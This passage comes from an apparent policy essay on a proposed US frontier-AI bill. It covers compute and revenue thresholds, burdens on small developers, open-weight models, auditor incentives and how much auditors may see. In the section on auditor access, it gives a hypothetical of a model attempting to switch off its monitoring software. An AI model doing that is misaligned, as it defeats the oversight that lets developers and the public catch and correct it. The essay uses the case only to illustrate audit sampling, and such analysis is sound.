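| $50 billion | 0.04% |

As a share of revenue, the smallest company pays a thousand times what the largest pays. If the cost were $20 million every year, the smallest would owe $60 million over three years, more than it earned.

The FRONTIER Act's tiers considerably reduce this problem. A company with $50 million in revenue and $300 million in AI spending is not a large developer, however much computing it used, so it must file the release and incident reports but does not need the framework or the audit. Any company that counts as large has spent at least $1 billion on AI in three years. The $20 million is at most 2% of that, and the company's investors are already covering losses many times greater.

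An opinion piece in the newsletter amuse on X argues that a firm with $5 billion in revenue can keep an assessor on retainer, but a laboratory of twelve engineers can't. Under the July text, that laboratory would need an audit only if it had spent $1 billion, and a licensed verification organization only if it had spent $10 billion. The piece is more persuasive about delay. If few organizations are qualified to assess frontier models, a young company could run short of money while it waits for one, even if it can afford the fee.

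The bill's timetable makes that worse. Today's leading companies would have a year from enactment to publish a framework and retain an auditor. A company that first qualifies as large after the law is in force would get only 90 days, or until the end of that first year, whichever is later. Congress could give later arrivals a full year too without weakening any of the duties. The July text also requires registration fees that cover the government's costs of running the register, but it doesn't specify how to divide those costs among the companies. Congress could set the fees in proportion to revenue.

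### Rich laboratories that sell nothing

The protection for small firms has a loophole for wealthy ones with little revenue. The FRONTIER Act counts a developer as large only if it meets both the revenue and spending tests. A laboratory that had raised $6 billion from investors, spent $4 billion of it on training, and earned $10 million from a few research contracts would not be a large developer under the bill, even though it might have one of the most capable models in the world. California's heavier duties wouldn't apply to it either.

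If the laboratory keeps the model for its own use, it doesn't have to publish a release report, because the bill requires one only when a developer makes a model available to others. Nor would the bill require a framework, an annual audit or summaries of internal risks, even though all the laboratory's risks come from internal use. The laboratory would still have to report critical incidents, and the Secretary of Commerce could issue an emergency order against it.

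A spending test alone, as in Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample text, would close the gap. Their test also counts planned spending, so it would cover a newly funded laboratory before its first big training run. The bill counts spending over the previous 36 months, so it would cover the laboratory only after it had spent the money. Dropping the revenue test would bring in some newcomers with no income, but they would already have spent at least $1 billion. Rep. Pramila Jayapal's proposed National AI Charter Act measures size by valuation instead and would require congressional approval for companies worth $1 billion or more. That would cover the imaginary laboratory, but requiring approval of a company is a much heavier burden than requiring an audit.

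### Thresholds that age

Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computing, so a fixed threshold gradually lets more capable models through. If training efficiency triples every year, a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today will take

10²⁶ ÷ 3² ≈ 1.1 × 10²⁵

in two years, about a ninth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold. After a third year the figure is 3.7 × 10²⁴, which is below the EU's line too.

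Tripling is a reasonable but uncertain assumption. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Algorithmic progress in language models* that the computing needed to reach a given performance had halved about every eight months since 2012, with a range of five to fourteen months. The central estimate is a factor of about 2.8 a year. A capability that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take about 3 × 10²⁵ in two years at the slowest rate in that range, and less than 4 × 10²⁴ at the fastest. The estimate covers pretraining and leaves out the gains from longer reasoning.

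A fixed threshold can also become too broad. As chips get cheaper, more companies can afford 10²⁶ operations, and a threshold that once covered only a few leading firms starts to cover others well behind them. An overseer could then spend its time on models that no longer present unusual risks.

The FRONTIER Act deals only with this second problem. The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, a new official, could raise the thresholds for computing, revenue and spending, but lowering any of them would take an act of Congress. The bill instructs the official to aim for thresholds that cover the models and developers that present catastrophic risk, taking account of gains in efficiency. If efficient new models turn out to be dangerous at 2 × 10²⁵ operations, the official would be expected to aim to cover them but could not lower the computing threshold to do so. The official must review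 the thresholds at least every two years, but need only publish findings on whether an increase is warranted.

The restriction protects small companies from an agency that wants to widen its reach and from incumbents that want the agency to burden their challengers. But because the official can only loosen the rules, companies near a threshold have good reason to lobby for an increase, and nobody can ask the agency for a decrease. Congress could allow the computing threshold to fall while leaving the company thresholds where they are. More firms would then have to report incidents and publish release reports, but only the large ones would need an auditor.

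### Who gains from each line

A rule that applies above a threshold of training compute, with no test of the company itself, favours developers that get good results with little compute, including those that train small models on the output of other companies' large ones. It also favours incumbents that already have compliance staff, because a small laboratory just over the threshold has the same duties as they do.

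Revenue thresholds favor labs funded by investors rather than sales. They burden companies with high revenue, even if most of it has nothing to do with AI. For example, a car maker with large sales that trained one model using more than 10²⁶ operations would face California's stricter requirements. Spending thresholds favor developers that spend less, and they cover well-funded newcomers early. A capability threshold would most benefit the developers that look least carefully for danger, unless someone else runs the tests.

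The leading companies have taken part in these choices. OpenAI and Anthropic helped shape the New York and Illinois laws before they passed, according to a reporter quoted by Broadband Breakfast. In September 2026, OpenAI's Chris Lehane said that federal rules should target "the handful of well-resourced laboratories developing the most capable systems", according to amuse on X. If OpenAI means that, it is asking for rules that spare its smaller rivals, the opposite of what Stigler's theory would predict. The amendments it requests in private would be a better test of its intentions, especially whether they would pull smaller companies into the expensive tiers.

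### Openly released models

Some developers publish a model's weights so that anyone can download, run and change it. Many newcomers depend on such models because they can build on them without paying to train their own. A rule that makes open release impossible would therefore harm many small companies beyond the developers it covers.

The FRONTIER Act's duties fit open models reasonably well. A developer can meet most of them before it releases the weights, by writing a framework, admitting an auditor, testing the model and publishing the results. Releasing the weights is one of the changes that can require a new risk assessment and report under the bill, and the duty to protect weights against theft covers only those that are not public. However, testers need to assume that somebody will remove the safeguards after release.

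Duties that depend on watching the model affect open and closed developers differently. A company that runs its model on its own servers can search the logs for misuse, but the publisher of an open model has no logs from other people's computers and may learn of an attack from the news. The 72-hour deadline for reporting an incident begins only when the developer has facts that make it reasonable to believe one has occurred. A publisher without such facts would not break the law by failing to report, but the government would hear less about open models than about closed ones.

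After an emergency order, a developer could close its own service and take down the download page, but it could not recall copies already downloaded. The order would extend to modified versions and to later models trained largely on the restricted model's output, but it would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act together with them. A stranger who runs an old copy at home seems to be outside all of these groups. Broadband Breakfast reports that the AI Kill Switch Act would go further and require covered companies to keep the ability to shut their systems down, which is impossible for weights already in circulation. But the bill may well not cover a model that its developer gives away, because it applies only if the operator has earned $500 million from the system.

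The July text is also somewhat unclear about companies that adapt open models. Suppose a start-up downloads a model that took 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train and uses another 10²² to fine-tune it for contract law. The bill's count includes both the original training run and later fine-tuning. On one reading, the start-up now has a frontier model and must report on it, although it did only a twenty-thousandth of the original developer's computing. On another, it hasn't trained a frontier model. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies a model generally takes on the duties of its provider only if it used more than a third of the original training computation. A similar American rule would exempt the start-up but still cover a company that substantially retrains an open model.

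### Evidence from Europe's data protection law

Economists have measured how another demanding technology law, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), affected small firms. The GDPR took effect in May 2018 and restricted how companies collect and use personal data.

*Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) examined more than 27,000 popular websites before and after that date, recording which outside technology suppliers they used for services such as advertising and audience measurement. Shortly after the law took effect, the websites used about 15% fewer suppliers, and concentration among suppliers rose by 17%. Suppliers owned by Google and Facebook gained relative share. The overall effects had faded by the end of 2018, but they persisted in advertising, the category that regulators watched most closely.

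*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's store from 2016 to 2019 and concluded that the GDPR drove out about a third of the available apps, and that the rate of new apps fell by half. Because the law affected apps across the whole store, the study had no clean comparison group of unaffected apps, so other changes in the store could explain part of these declines.

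Both studies support the worry that regulation can favour incumbents, but neither provides estimates that can be applied to frontier AI. The GDPR applied to companies of almost every size, including app makers with a few employees. The FRONTIER Act's expensive duties start at $1 billion in spending, so the small firms most like those app makers would be exempt from them.

The websites' behaviour may be the better guide. They chose their suppliers, and many dropped some of the smaller ones when the legal risk rose. Business customers could do the same with AI developers. The lawyer Jonathan Tam, in *United States*, already advises companies that use AI models to review their contracts with developers for new safety and reporting duties. A hospital or bank might come to insist on a model whose maker has passed an outside audit. A start-up would then have to buy an audit or lose the customer,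 even if the statute exempted it. A cheaper, simpler voluntary audit for small developers might help.

The chief economist of CCIA, an American trade group, put the cost of AI rules much higher, estimating in November 2025 that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, as Broadband Breakfast reports. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, and the estimate depends on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity. It covers state AI laws in general and doesn't compare large developers with small ones. California's SB 53, which has applied since January 2026, could eventually make that comparison possible, but so few companies train models above 10²⁶ operations that researchers will probably have to study them case by case.

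## Who chooses, pays and licenses the auditors

In most industries, the company being audited picks the auditor, pays the fee and decides whether to renew the contract. This arrangement, called *auditee-pays*, lets a government have companies inspected without employing inspectors, but it makes the auditor's income depend on the company it is judging.

### When a lenient report pays

An auditor who finds a serious fault can report it plainly or play it down. A plain report may cost her the client. A soft one may cost her a fine or her licence if somebody later exposes it. In a simple model of the choice, *q* is the added chance of losing the client after a strict report, *F* is the fees that client would have paid in future, *p* is the chance of exposure after a lenient report, and *L* is the penalty. A lenient report pays when

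*q × F > p × L*

To use invented figures, suppose a strict report makes the developer 50 percentage points more likely to change auditors, which would cost the auditor $10 million in future fees. If the auditor is lenient instead, it has a 5% chance of being exposed and losing $50 million.

Expected cost of a strict report: 0.5 × $10 million = $5 million

Expected cost of a lenient report: 0.05 × $50 million = $2.5 million

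The lenient report leaves the auditor better off by $2.5 million on average. If a legislature doubled either the penalty or the chance of exposure, the two reports would only become equally profitable. Under random assignment, an official draws the auditor's name from a list each year and the developer has no say, so a strict report no longer costs the auditor any fees from that client. *q* falls to zero, and even the original penalty is enough to make the honest report more profitable.

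Fines are limited by what an auditor can pay. A firm with $8 million in assets cannot pay a $50 million fine, so with a 5 percent chance of being fined, its expected penalty is at most $400,000. A large fine might deter a global accounting firm but have little effect on the small organizations that now evaluate AI models.

Losing a licence can cost an auditor more, because it ends the fees from every client at once. If an auditor has *n* clients who each pay about the same, leniency toward one of them is profitable when *q × F > p × n × F*, which simplifies to *q > p × n*. With the figures above, an auditor needs more than ten clients before the threat of losing her licence outweighs the threat of losing one client. An AI auditor may never have that many, because so few companies train frontier models.

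### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The best evidence on whether changing these incentives works comes from an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). The researchers worked with the state's pollution regulator to change how industrial plants got their environmental audits. Since 1996 the High Court of Gujarat had required heavily polluting plants to hire auditors, who visited in three seasons each year, measured emissions and sent a report to the plant and the regulator.

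The system's rules limited an audit firm to three years in a row at the same plant, required each team to be recertified every two years, and let the regulator strike off an auditor who filed inaccurate reports. Even so, a plant could reportedly buy an audit for as little as $200 to $300. That was often less than the cost of taking the measurements, so auditors had probably skipped some of them.

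The experiment covered 473 plants in Ahmedabad and Surat. According to 3ie, which helped to fund the research, 233 of them entered a new system, while the rest went on choosing and paying their own auditors. The new system differed in four ways:

1. A random draw decided which auditor a plant had to use.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee, set in advance and high enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
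3. An independent technical agency repeated a random 20% of the auditor's readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
4. From the second year, the auditor's pay depended on how accurate those repeat visits showed the readings to be.

Toward the end of the second year, the same agencies also made surprise visits to a sample of plants in the old system so that the researchers could compare the auditors' figures with real pollution levels. In the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just under the limit, where they would presumably attract less attention than very low ones.

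In Gujarat, auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report compliance, a fall of 23 percentage points. Some auditors worked in both systems at the same time, and they reported more truthfully about the plants that had not hired them, so the improvement didn't come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones. Most of the false reporting stopped when the incentives changed, which counts against an argument by Max Bazerman and others that auditors deeply involved in a client's interests find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial.

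About six months after the last audit, Duflo and colleagues measured pollution at all the plants and found that the new system had reduced it by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts. The researchers found that the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit, so those plants risked the most from accurate reports. If the regulator had never punished anyone, better audits would probably have reduced pollution much less.

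Every plant in the new system got all four changes, so the experiment cannot show which mattered most. Duflo and colleagues have some non-experimental evidence that paying auditors for accuracy helped on its own. Under the old system, the three-year limit on how long an auditor could work for one plant had clearly failed to keep auditors honest.

An AI regulator could copy the random draw and the central pool fairly easily. The re-checks would also be valuable. In the invented example, a 20% chance of a re-check that always exposes a lenient report would raise the expected penalty to $10 million. That is more than the fees at risk, even if the developer still picks the auditor. If re-checks caught only half of the lenient reports, the expected penalty would be $5 million and the auditor would again break even.

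Catching them would be harder than in Gujarat, where a second team could measure the same pollutant at the same outlet, because two honest teams may test the same AI model and disagree. Anka Reuel, a Stanford doctoral candidate who works on AI evaluations, explained in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that there are more sources of variation when testers evaluate a whole system rather than a single model, and more still when several agents work together. Re-checks would work better for the factual parts of an audit, such as whether staff ran every test that the safety framework required, because a second auditor can look at the same records and should find the same answer.

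### Credit ratings before and after 1974

Credit rating agencies, which grade the risk that a borrower will fail to repay, offer a rare chance to see what happens when the payer changes. S&P charged investors for its ratings until July 1974, when it began charging the companies that issued the bonds. Its rival Moody's had done the same four years earlier.

*Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compared Moody's and S&P's ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P started charging issuers too, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared. A general change in the bond market can't easily explain this, because it should have moved Moody's ratings as well.

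S&P's ratings rose by an average of about 20% of one rating category, which lowered the interest on a bond by roughly a tenth of a percentage point and saved the issuer $51,000 a year in 1974 money. The ratings rose only for bonds whose issuers probably paid higher fees or had more to gain from a better rating.

A higher rating may still be correct. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) examined the same switches and reached a much more favourable conclusion. When an issuer has a contract with an agency, it may share information that it keeps from the public. The more optimistic ratings from agencies that charged issuers predicted higher future profits. Those agencies also became more accurate and timely at predicting defaults, relative to agencies that charged investors.

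Both findings could be true. S&P may have learned more about its new clients and also given more lenient ratings to those with the most business to offer. Even if auditee-pays improved the flow of information about bonds, that is a poor reason to adopt it for AI, because a law can compel a developer to open its records to an auditor it did not choose or pay.

Credit ratings did far more damage before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks packaged loans and paid agencies to grade the packages. The policy analyst Keller Scholl recounts in *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* that if someone at one agency thought a package did not deserve the top grade, the bank went to a more compliant competitor. An agency that refused to give undeserved grades would have lost its share of a booming market. Agencies that gave them were not penalized for about a decade, and Scholl judges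 that the penalties were never large enough to threaten an agency's survival.

*Information Acquisition and Rating Agencies* argues that ratings probably became distorted more because financial rules relied on them than because of who paid for them. If a bank may hold less capital against a highly rated bond, the bank benefits from the rating whether or not it is accurate. An AI law could create the same kind of demand by giving legal benefits, such as protection from lawsuits, to any developer whose verifier approves its safeguards. Developers would try harder to find a verifier willing to approve them as those benefits grew.

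### Separating the auditor from the client

The most direct remedy is for a regulator to assign the auditor. AI audits require several kinds of expertise, so the regulator might keep separate lists for, say, biological risks and computer security, and draw a name from each. A developer would need to be able to refuse an auditor who also works closely with a competitor. But unlimited refusals would let it reject names until it got an auditor it wanted, so the rules might allow only one refusal per round.

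A pooled levy would stop an individual developer from withholding the fee. Suppose five companies each spend $10 billion on AI over three years, the minimum for the FRONTIER Act's top tier, and auditing all five costs $100 million a year. A levy of 0.6% on their AI spending would cover the audits. At the same rate, a company that had only just reached $1 billion over three years would pay about $2 million a year, so the levy need not be ruinous for a newcomer. Someone would still have to set the budget, and if the companies vote on it, they can underfund an auditor they dislike.

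Rotation, which limits how long an auditor may keep one client, reduces the future fees at stake. If the $10 million in the invented example is five more years at $2 million each, an auditor with one year left risks $1 million by reporting strictly, which is less than the expected penalty of $2.5 million for leniency. An auditor with three years left risks $3 million and would still gain from leniency. The Gujarat limit was also three years and did little good, probably because auditors had almost no fear of exposure and a strict one would have struggled to find another plant. Frequent rotation also discards what an auditor has learned about a company. Where only three or four firms can do the work, each can expect to get the same client back soon.

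An auditor's personal finances and career can also create conflicts of interest. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) points out that some AI assessors are likely to come from AI companies and still own shares that they cannot yet sell. Others may later take a job at a company they assessed. A cooling-off period bars such moves for a year or two, but an engineer may turn down an audit job if it would close off half of her future employers. For former AI company employees, it may be enough to require that they declare their shares and stay off audits of their old company.

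Banning auditors from doing other business with the companies they audit addresses a conflict of interest that random assignment does not. Arthur Andersen audited the energy company Enron and also earned millions in consulting fees from it. According to Koivula and Tlaie, the firm ignored signs of fraud because it did not want to upset a valuable client. If an AI auditor also had $30 million of consulting work from the developer, the developer could punish a strict report by cancelling that work, even if the auditor had been chosen by lottery.

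After Enron, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which placed the auditors of public companies under a private, nonprofit corporation, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. The board decides who may audit public companies, investigates auditors and fines them. The Act also restricts the other services auditors may sell to the companies they audit. Three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) testified in favour of compulsory auditor rotation, but Congress did not adopt it.

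The companies still choose and pay their auditors. In the model's terms, the board raises the chance of exposure and the penalty but does not reduce the client's power to leave. In 2013, Duflo and colleagues wrote that they knew of no enacted reform anywhere that had fundamentally changed the incentives of third-party auditors. Politicians can also remove the overseer. In 2025 the House of Representatives voted to abolish the accounting board and give its work to the SEC, but the provision did not pass the Senate.

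An overseer of this kind would still help with AI, because nobody can now bar a bad AI auditor from practising, and a developer that wants an easy audit can hire whoever offers one. But the accounting board took over supervision of a profession that already had thousands of practitioners and agreed rules about what accounts should contain. An AI board would first have to work out what a competent audit looks like.

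### Licensed verifiers

Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Jack Clark of Anthropic have proposed a more ambitious scheme called *regulatory markets*. Under the 2023 version that Scholl describes, the government sets the safety outcomes that companies must achieve and licenses private regulators to ensure that they do. These regulators could impose meaningful penalties on developers, and would lose their licences if they failed to secure the outcomes. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which such a market would regulate.

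Fathom, a nonprofit that takes no corporate donations, turned a similar idea into a proposal for independent verification organizations in June 2025. Developers that joined voluntarily would gain partial protection from liability, but each would need certification from a licensed verifier of its choice. Scholl objects that Fathom dropped the intermediate penalties. A verifier that disapproves of a developer's conduct can only refuse certification, and it then loses a paying client.

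California has since passed two laws in this area. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that Governor Gavin Newsom signed both in September, on the day OpenAI formally endorsed them. Anthropic had backed them in August. SB 813 establishes a state framework for independent verification organizations, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors. A registry lets customers and officials see who the auditors are and could give the state a way to remove bad auditors. But it doesn't change the incentives in the model unless the state also assigns the auditors or controls their fees.

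Illinois's SB 315 will require annual audits, which guarantees some work for auditors as a group, but each auditor will still have to win clients if developers choose their auditors.

The July text of the FRONTIER Act has different rules for its two kinds of outside check. A large developer's annual auditor, which checks whether the company has followed its own safety framework, needs no licence. It must have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting with people who know frontier model safety. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result, so a developer can't pay a bonus for a clean report. The fee rule doesn't stop a developer from replacing its auditor the next year over an unfavourable report. The bill also doesn't specify whether a consulting contract counts as a financial interest.

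A very large developer picks its verification organization from the licence holders. To get a licence, an applicant must send the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security a plan that sets out its tests, how it will keep them current, its subcontractors and its staff's qualifications. To grant the licence, the Under Secretary must find that the applicant has shown its independence from the AI industry and that every part of the plan is adequate.

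The grounds for taking a licence away are broad. The Under Secretary must write rules that require revocation on findings such as these:

- The verifier's plan is materially misleading, or the verifier departs from it in a way that seriously impairs its work.
- A change in the verifier's circumstances compromises its independence from the industry.
- New technology makes its methods obsolete.
- Models that it verified turn out not to have adequate protection against catastrophic risk.

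A verifier can escape the last of these by showing that it found the fault and recommended an adequate repair, which the developer failed to make. This gives verifiers a strong reason to put faults in writing, which is useful when a developer can dismiss its verifier. It might also lead a cautious verifier to recommend every repair it can think of to avoid blame for later failures, making it harder for the developer to pick out the few serious problems.

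The bill leaves the detailed conflict rules to the Under Secretary. Those rules must require verifiers to report where their money comes from and to audit the independence of their own staff and leaders. The lead partner must certify in each report that the verifier is free from conflicts. The bill bans linking an unlicensed auditor's fee to the result, but it has no such ban for licensed verifiers. The Under Secretary could add one by rule, or Congress could add one to the bill in a single sentence.

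The bill makes licensed verifiers immune from claims for losses caused by a catastrophe involving a model they assessed, except for death or serious injury that results from wilful misconduct. Koivula and Tlaie describe a different arrangement for steam boilers. After a boiler exploded at a German brewery in 1865 and killed a person, more than 20 business owners founded an association that both inspected boilers and insured them. An inspector that also insures a boiler loses money if it passes a bad one. Few organizations could insure an AI developer against a disaster that killed thousands, and without some protection there might be no verifiers. But under the bill's immunity, the threat of losing their licence is almost the only deterrent verifiers face.

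This is how the arrangements compare:

| Arrangement | Who picks the auditor | Who pays | Who approves auditors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old system | The plant | The plant | The state regulator |
| Gujarat, new system | A random draw | A central pool | The state regulator |
| US company accounts | The company | The company | The accounting board |
| FRONTIER Act, annual audit | The developer | The developer | Nobody |
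| FRONTIER Act, licensed verifier | The developer, from licence holders | The developer, by implication | The Under Secretary |

Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, told CNBC his organization helped draft language for the bill. OpenAI's Chris Lehane said he had met one of the sponsors to support the verifier provision. That provision lets a developer choose its verifier, so OpenAI's support would be more impressive if the company still backed the provision after an amendment removed that choice.

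### Competition between verifiers

Freedman argues that competing verifiers can keep improving their methods as the technology advances, which a fixed statute cannot do. The government can revoke the licence of any verifier whose work "does not hold up in the field", in the words of Fathom's statement on the bill. Freedman also wants to separate technical findings from political decisions. In an essay that Scholl quotes, he wrote that verifiers could "insulate the facts" from the "coercive choices" of politics.

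He told CNBC that evaluators without government oversight could come to depend on AI companies for revenue, which would give them an incentive to rubber-stamp. He proposes licensing evaluators to prevent this. Scholl doubts that a licence is enough, since the government had also certified the rating agencies that graded bad loans as safe. Scholl expects verifiers to compete for developers by being quick and cheap and by asking for no more than the minimum.

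In some markets, customers would prevent this. Someone buying a building wants a strict fire inspector because she doesn't want to lose the building. Scholl thinks some buyers of AI would prefer a lenient verifier, because they would get more features and other people would bear much of the risk. For example, a marketing firm that uses a model to write advertisements loses nothing directly if a stranger uses the same model to attack a water company.

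He is also sceptical that anyone would use the licence against a large verifier. When the crypto exchange FTX collapsed, its accountants faced a fine of just $745,000. Arthur Andersen's customers did abandon it after Enron, but governments have since avoided destroying big accounting firms because so few are left. A market with three AI verifiers would have the same problem much sooner. If the Under Secretary revoked one verifier's licence, the other two might be unable to take on its clients.

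Scholl doubts that verifiers would be insulated from politics, pointing out that the evidence for the safety of vaccines hasn't kept them from becoming a political issue. The FRONTIER Act gives his doubts some support. The Secretary of Commerce appoints the Under Secretary, who grants and revokes the licences. Expert panels can advise on these decisions, but the text does not make their advice binding. An administration that disliked a strict verifier might declare its methods obsolete. A verifier also depends on the developer for its contract, so it has reason to please both the developer and the Under Secretary.

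Random assignment would remove the pressure to please clients. Scholl notes that reformers have proposed it for rating agencies, but he thinks it would destroy the competition that is supposed to make Fathom's verifiers innovate. It would end competition for clients, but verifiers could still compete on accuracy, as the auditors in Gujarat did in the second year, when their pay depended on it. A regulator could give more assignments to verifiers whose findings held up in re-checks, or who found faults that others had missed. But judging accuracy requires knowing the right answer, and for many questions about AI models nobody knows it yet. Until re-checks become reliable, a regulator could reward the parts of the work it can verify and pay a flat fee for the rest.

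The July text already has a version of the re-check. The Under Secretary may order an extra assessment of a very large developer at any time to reproduce or validate a verifier's findings. But the text doesn't require the Under Secretary to use this power, or a different verifier to do the work. In Gujarat, the auditors knew that somebody else would re-check one reading in five. Congress could likewise require a different verifier to re-check a fixed share of findings.

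### Who is available, and who funds them

All of these schemes need more auditors than exist. Kevin Werbach, who directs an AI research lab at the Wharton School, told CNBC that the field was "not robust enough right now". It consists mainly of small organizations, such as METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, and a few large consulting and accounting firms. METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff. Vals AI, a for-profit start-up that tests models on industry-specific tasks, grew from eight employees to about 30 in 2026 and announced a $40 million funding round in August.

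As of August 2026, METR had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, according to its *Updates* (2026), compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) announced one of its earlier large grants, about $17 million through the Audacious Project, a collaborative funding initiative. Donations now pay for nearly all of its work, apart from a small contract with the European AI Office.

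METR accepts no money from AI companies, or donations made by their employees or at their direction. It took no payment from OpenAI when two METR employees and a contractor investigated the Hugging Face break-in. Although developers pay METR no fee, they could still respond to a harsh report by withholding access to their models or the free computing credits that METR uses in its work.

The credits can be worth hundreds of thousands of dollars. METR (2026) disclosed that an attacker stole a key to its account with a model developer and, over three weeks, used credits that would have cost about $600,000. The developer had given METR these credits for free.

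The FRONTIER Act requires a verifier to show "its independence from the artificial intelligence industry", and its rules will have to address the free computing that developers give evaluators. Any evaluator needs to run the model under test, so it makes little sense to treat computing for that purpose as a subsidy. Credits that support an evaluator's other research are closer to a donation. A simple rule would require the developer to supply the computing an audit needs and the verifier to pay for the rest, or at least disclose it.

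Philanthropy has been useful while there is no better source of money, but it is an odd basis for a legal duty because donors can lose interest and they choose which questions to fund. Consulting firms charge for the work instead. Anthropic is paying Accenture directly for staff from Accenture's AI business, Faculty, to test safeguards from inside Anthropic. Anthropic acknowledged that there is no settled way to fund independent evaluation, and said the money should come from pooled or government sources in the long term. That would be considerably better than the July text, under which the developer would hire its own verifier.

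A shortage of auditors also affects competition between developers. Suppose there are three auditors, each able to audit two developers a year, and eight developers need an audit. If the six oldest developers renew their contracts every year, the two newest have to wait. A wealthy incumbent could make the wait longer by hiring two auditors when it needs only one, or by demanding that its auditor work for nobody else.

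Under the July text, developers could be fined while they wait in that queue. The duty to retain a licensed verifier begins a year after the Under Secretary licenses the first one "with capacity to accept an engagement". Read literally, the text would start that year for every very large developer once a single small verifier with room for one client was licensed. A company that crosses the threshold later may have only 90 days. If it misses the deadline, it risks a penalty of up to $1 million a day, and the bill has no exception for a developer that every verifier has turned away.

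Companies that spend at least $10 billion on AI in three years can probably find a verifier if one exists. The separate duty to hire a compliance auditor is a greater risk for smaller challengers, since it starts at $1 billion and carries the same maximum penalty. The competence requirement for these auditors is sensible, but it excludes most ordinary auditors.

The Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit office, would have to report every year on how many licensed verifiers there are, whether they can meet demand, what keeps new ones out and how independent they are. These are the right questions, but with only one report a year, a new verifier could wait months for a license before Congress read about the delay. The report would also leave out the unlicensed auditors that smaller developers need.

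Congress could suspend the penalty for any developer that has applied to every qualified auditor and found none with an opening, provided it accepts the first opening offered. Congress could also forbid exclusive contracts. Central assignment would go further, because the official who draws the names would also set the audit schedule and could give a newcomer the next opening even if an incumbent wanted it.

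## What auditors may see and what they may publish

A company that can neither choose nor pay its auditor can still decide what she sees. If she may examine only what the company selects, her independence is of little use. If the company can also edit her report, the public may never learn what she found.

Suppose a developer claims that its model has never tried to switch off the software that monitors it. The company holds 10,000 logs of the model at work, and 200 of them, or 2%, show an attempt. An auditor who reads 150 logs drawn at random will very probably see at least one:

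1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰ ≈ 0.95

If the company picks the 150 logs, the auditor may see none of the attempts, and she could read ten times as many logs without learning more. She would also see none if she sampled at random from only the June logs and all 200 attempts took place in August. Finding no attempts is good evidence for the company's claim if she sampled at random from all the logs, but it is worth very little in the other two cases. The published sentence ("we reviewed 150 logs and found no attempts") would be the same in all three.

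An outside reviewer with limited access can still publish an unwelcome verdict. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the section of an Anthropic risk report on AI systems speeding up AI research, and concluded that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used its models. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, because of its sample size, its framing and the coarseness of its questions. But METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* also notes that the report rested substantially on evidence Anthropic had not published, and that METR had seen only some of this evidence, through other work with the company. A reviewer in that position can show that an argument is weak, but will find it much harder to establish whether its conclusion is true.

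### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show readers how far to trust an audit. At each higher level, the auditor sees more and relies less on the company's own claims.

| Level | What the auditor works from | What she still takes on trust | Feasible now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Largely what the company tells her, mostly about one system | Much of the company's account | Yes, it matches the best current practice |
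| AAL-2 | More non-public information, about risks across the company | Less of the company's account | A near-term goal for the leading companies |
| AAL-3 | The full range of relevant systems, processes and risks | That the company has not mounted a serious deception | No |
| AAL-4 | The same, with enough verification to detect deception | Nothing that would materially change her conclusions | No |

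In the invented case, an AAL-1 auditor might read the logs the company hands her. At AAL-2 she might draw her own sample and question the engineers who run the monitor. At AAL-3 she might also inspect the systems that write and store the logs. She could rule out that somebody had deleted the August logs before she arrived only at AAL-4. Brundage and colleagues say that auditors lack the technical and organizational capacity for the top two levels, and they want the leading companies to start pilots.

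The paper recommends AAL-1 as the starting point for frontier AI in general, defined as systems no more than a year behind the best, and AAL-2 for the companies closest to the front. This division is sensible for newcomers, since a challenger that trails the leaders would face the lighter audit. The paper's contributors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would get some of the work if companies took its advice, but also several academics who would not.

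An audit's conclusions can also become misleading within days or weeks, because developers constantly adjust their models and the software around them. Brundage and colleagues therefore want each finding to include the assumptions it depends on, and to lapse automatically when one of them no longer holds.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that AI companies host *embedded evaluators*, outside assessors who work inside the company with access close to an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised on 12 September to do the same. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported that, in difficult negotiations, both companies had sought significant control over what the evaluators could publish because they feared for their trade secrets. A person familiar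 with the talks said Anthropic then became more open. Anthropic announced its terms with METR on 15 October. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November and named four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

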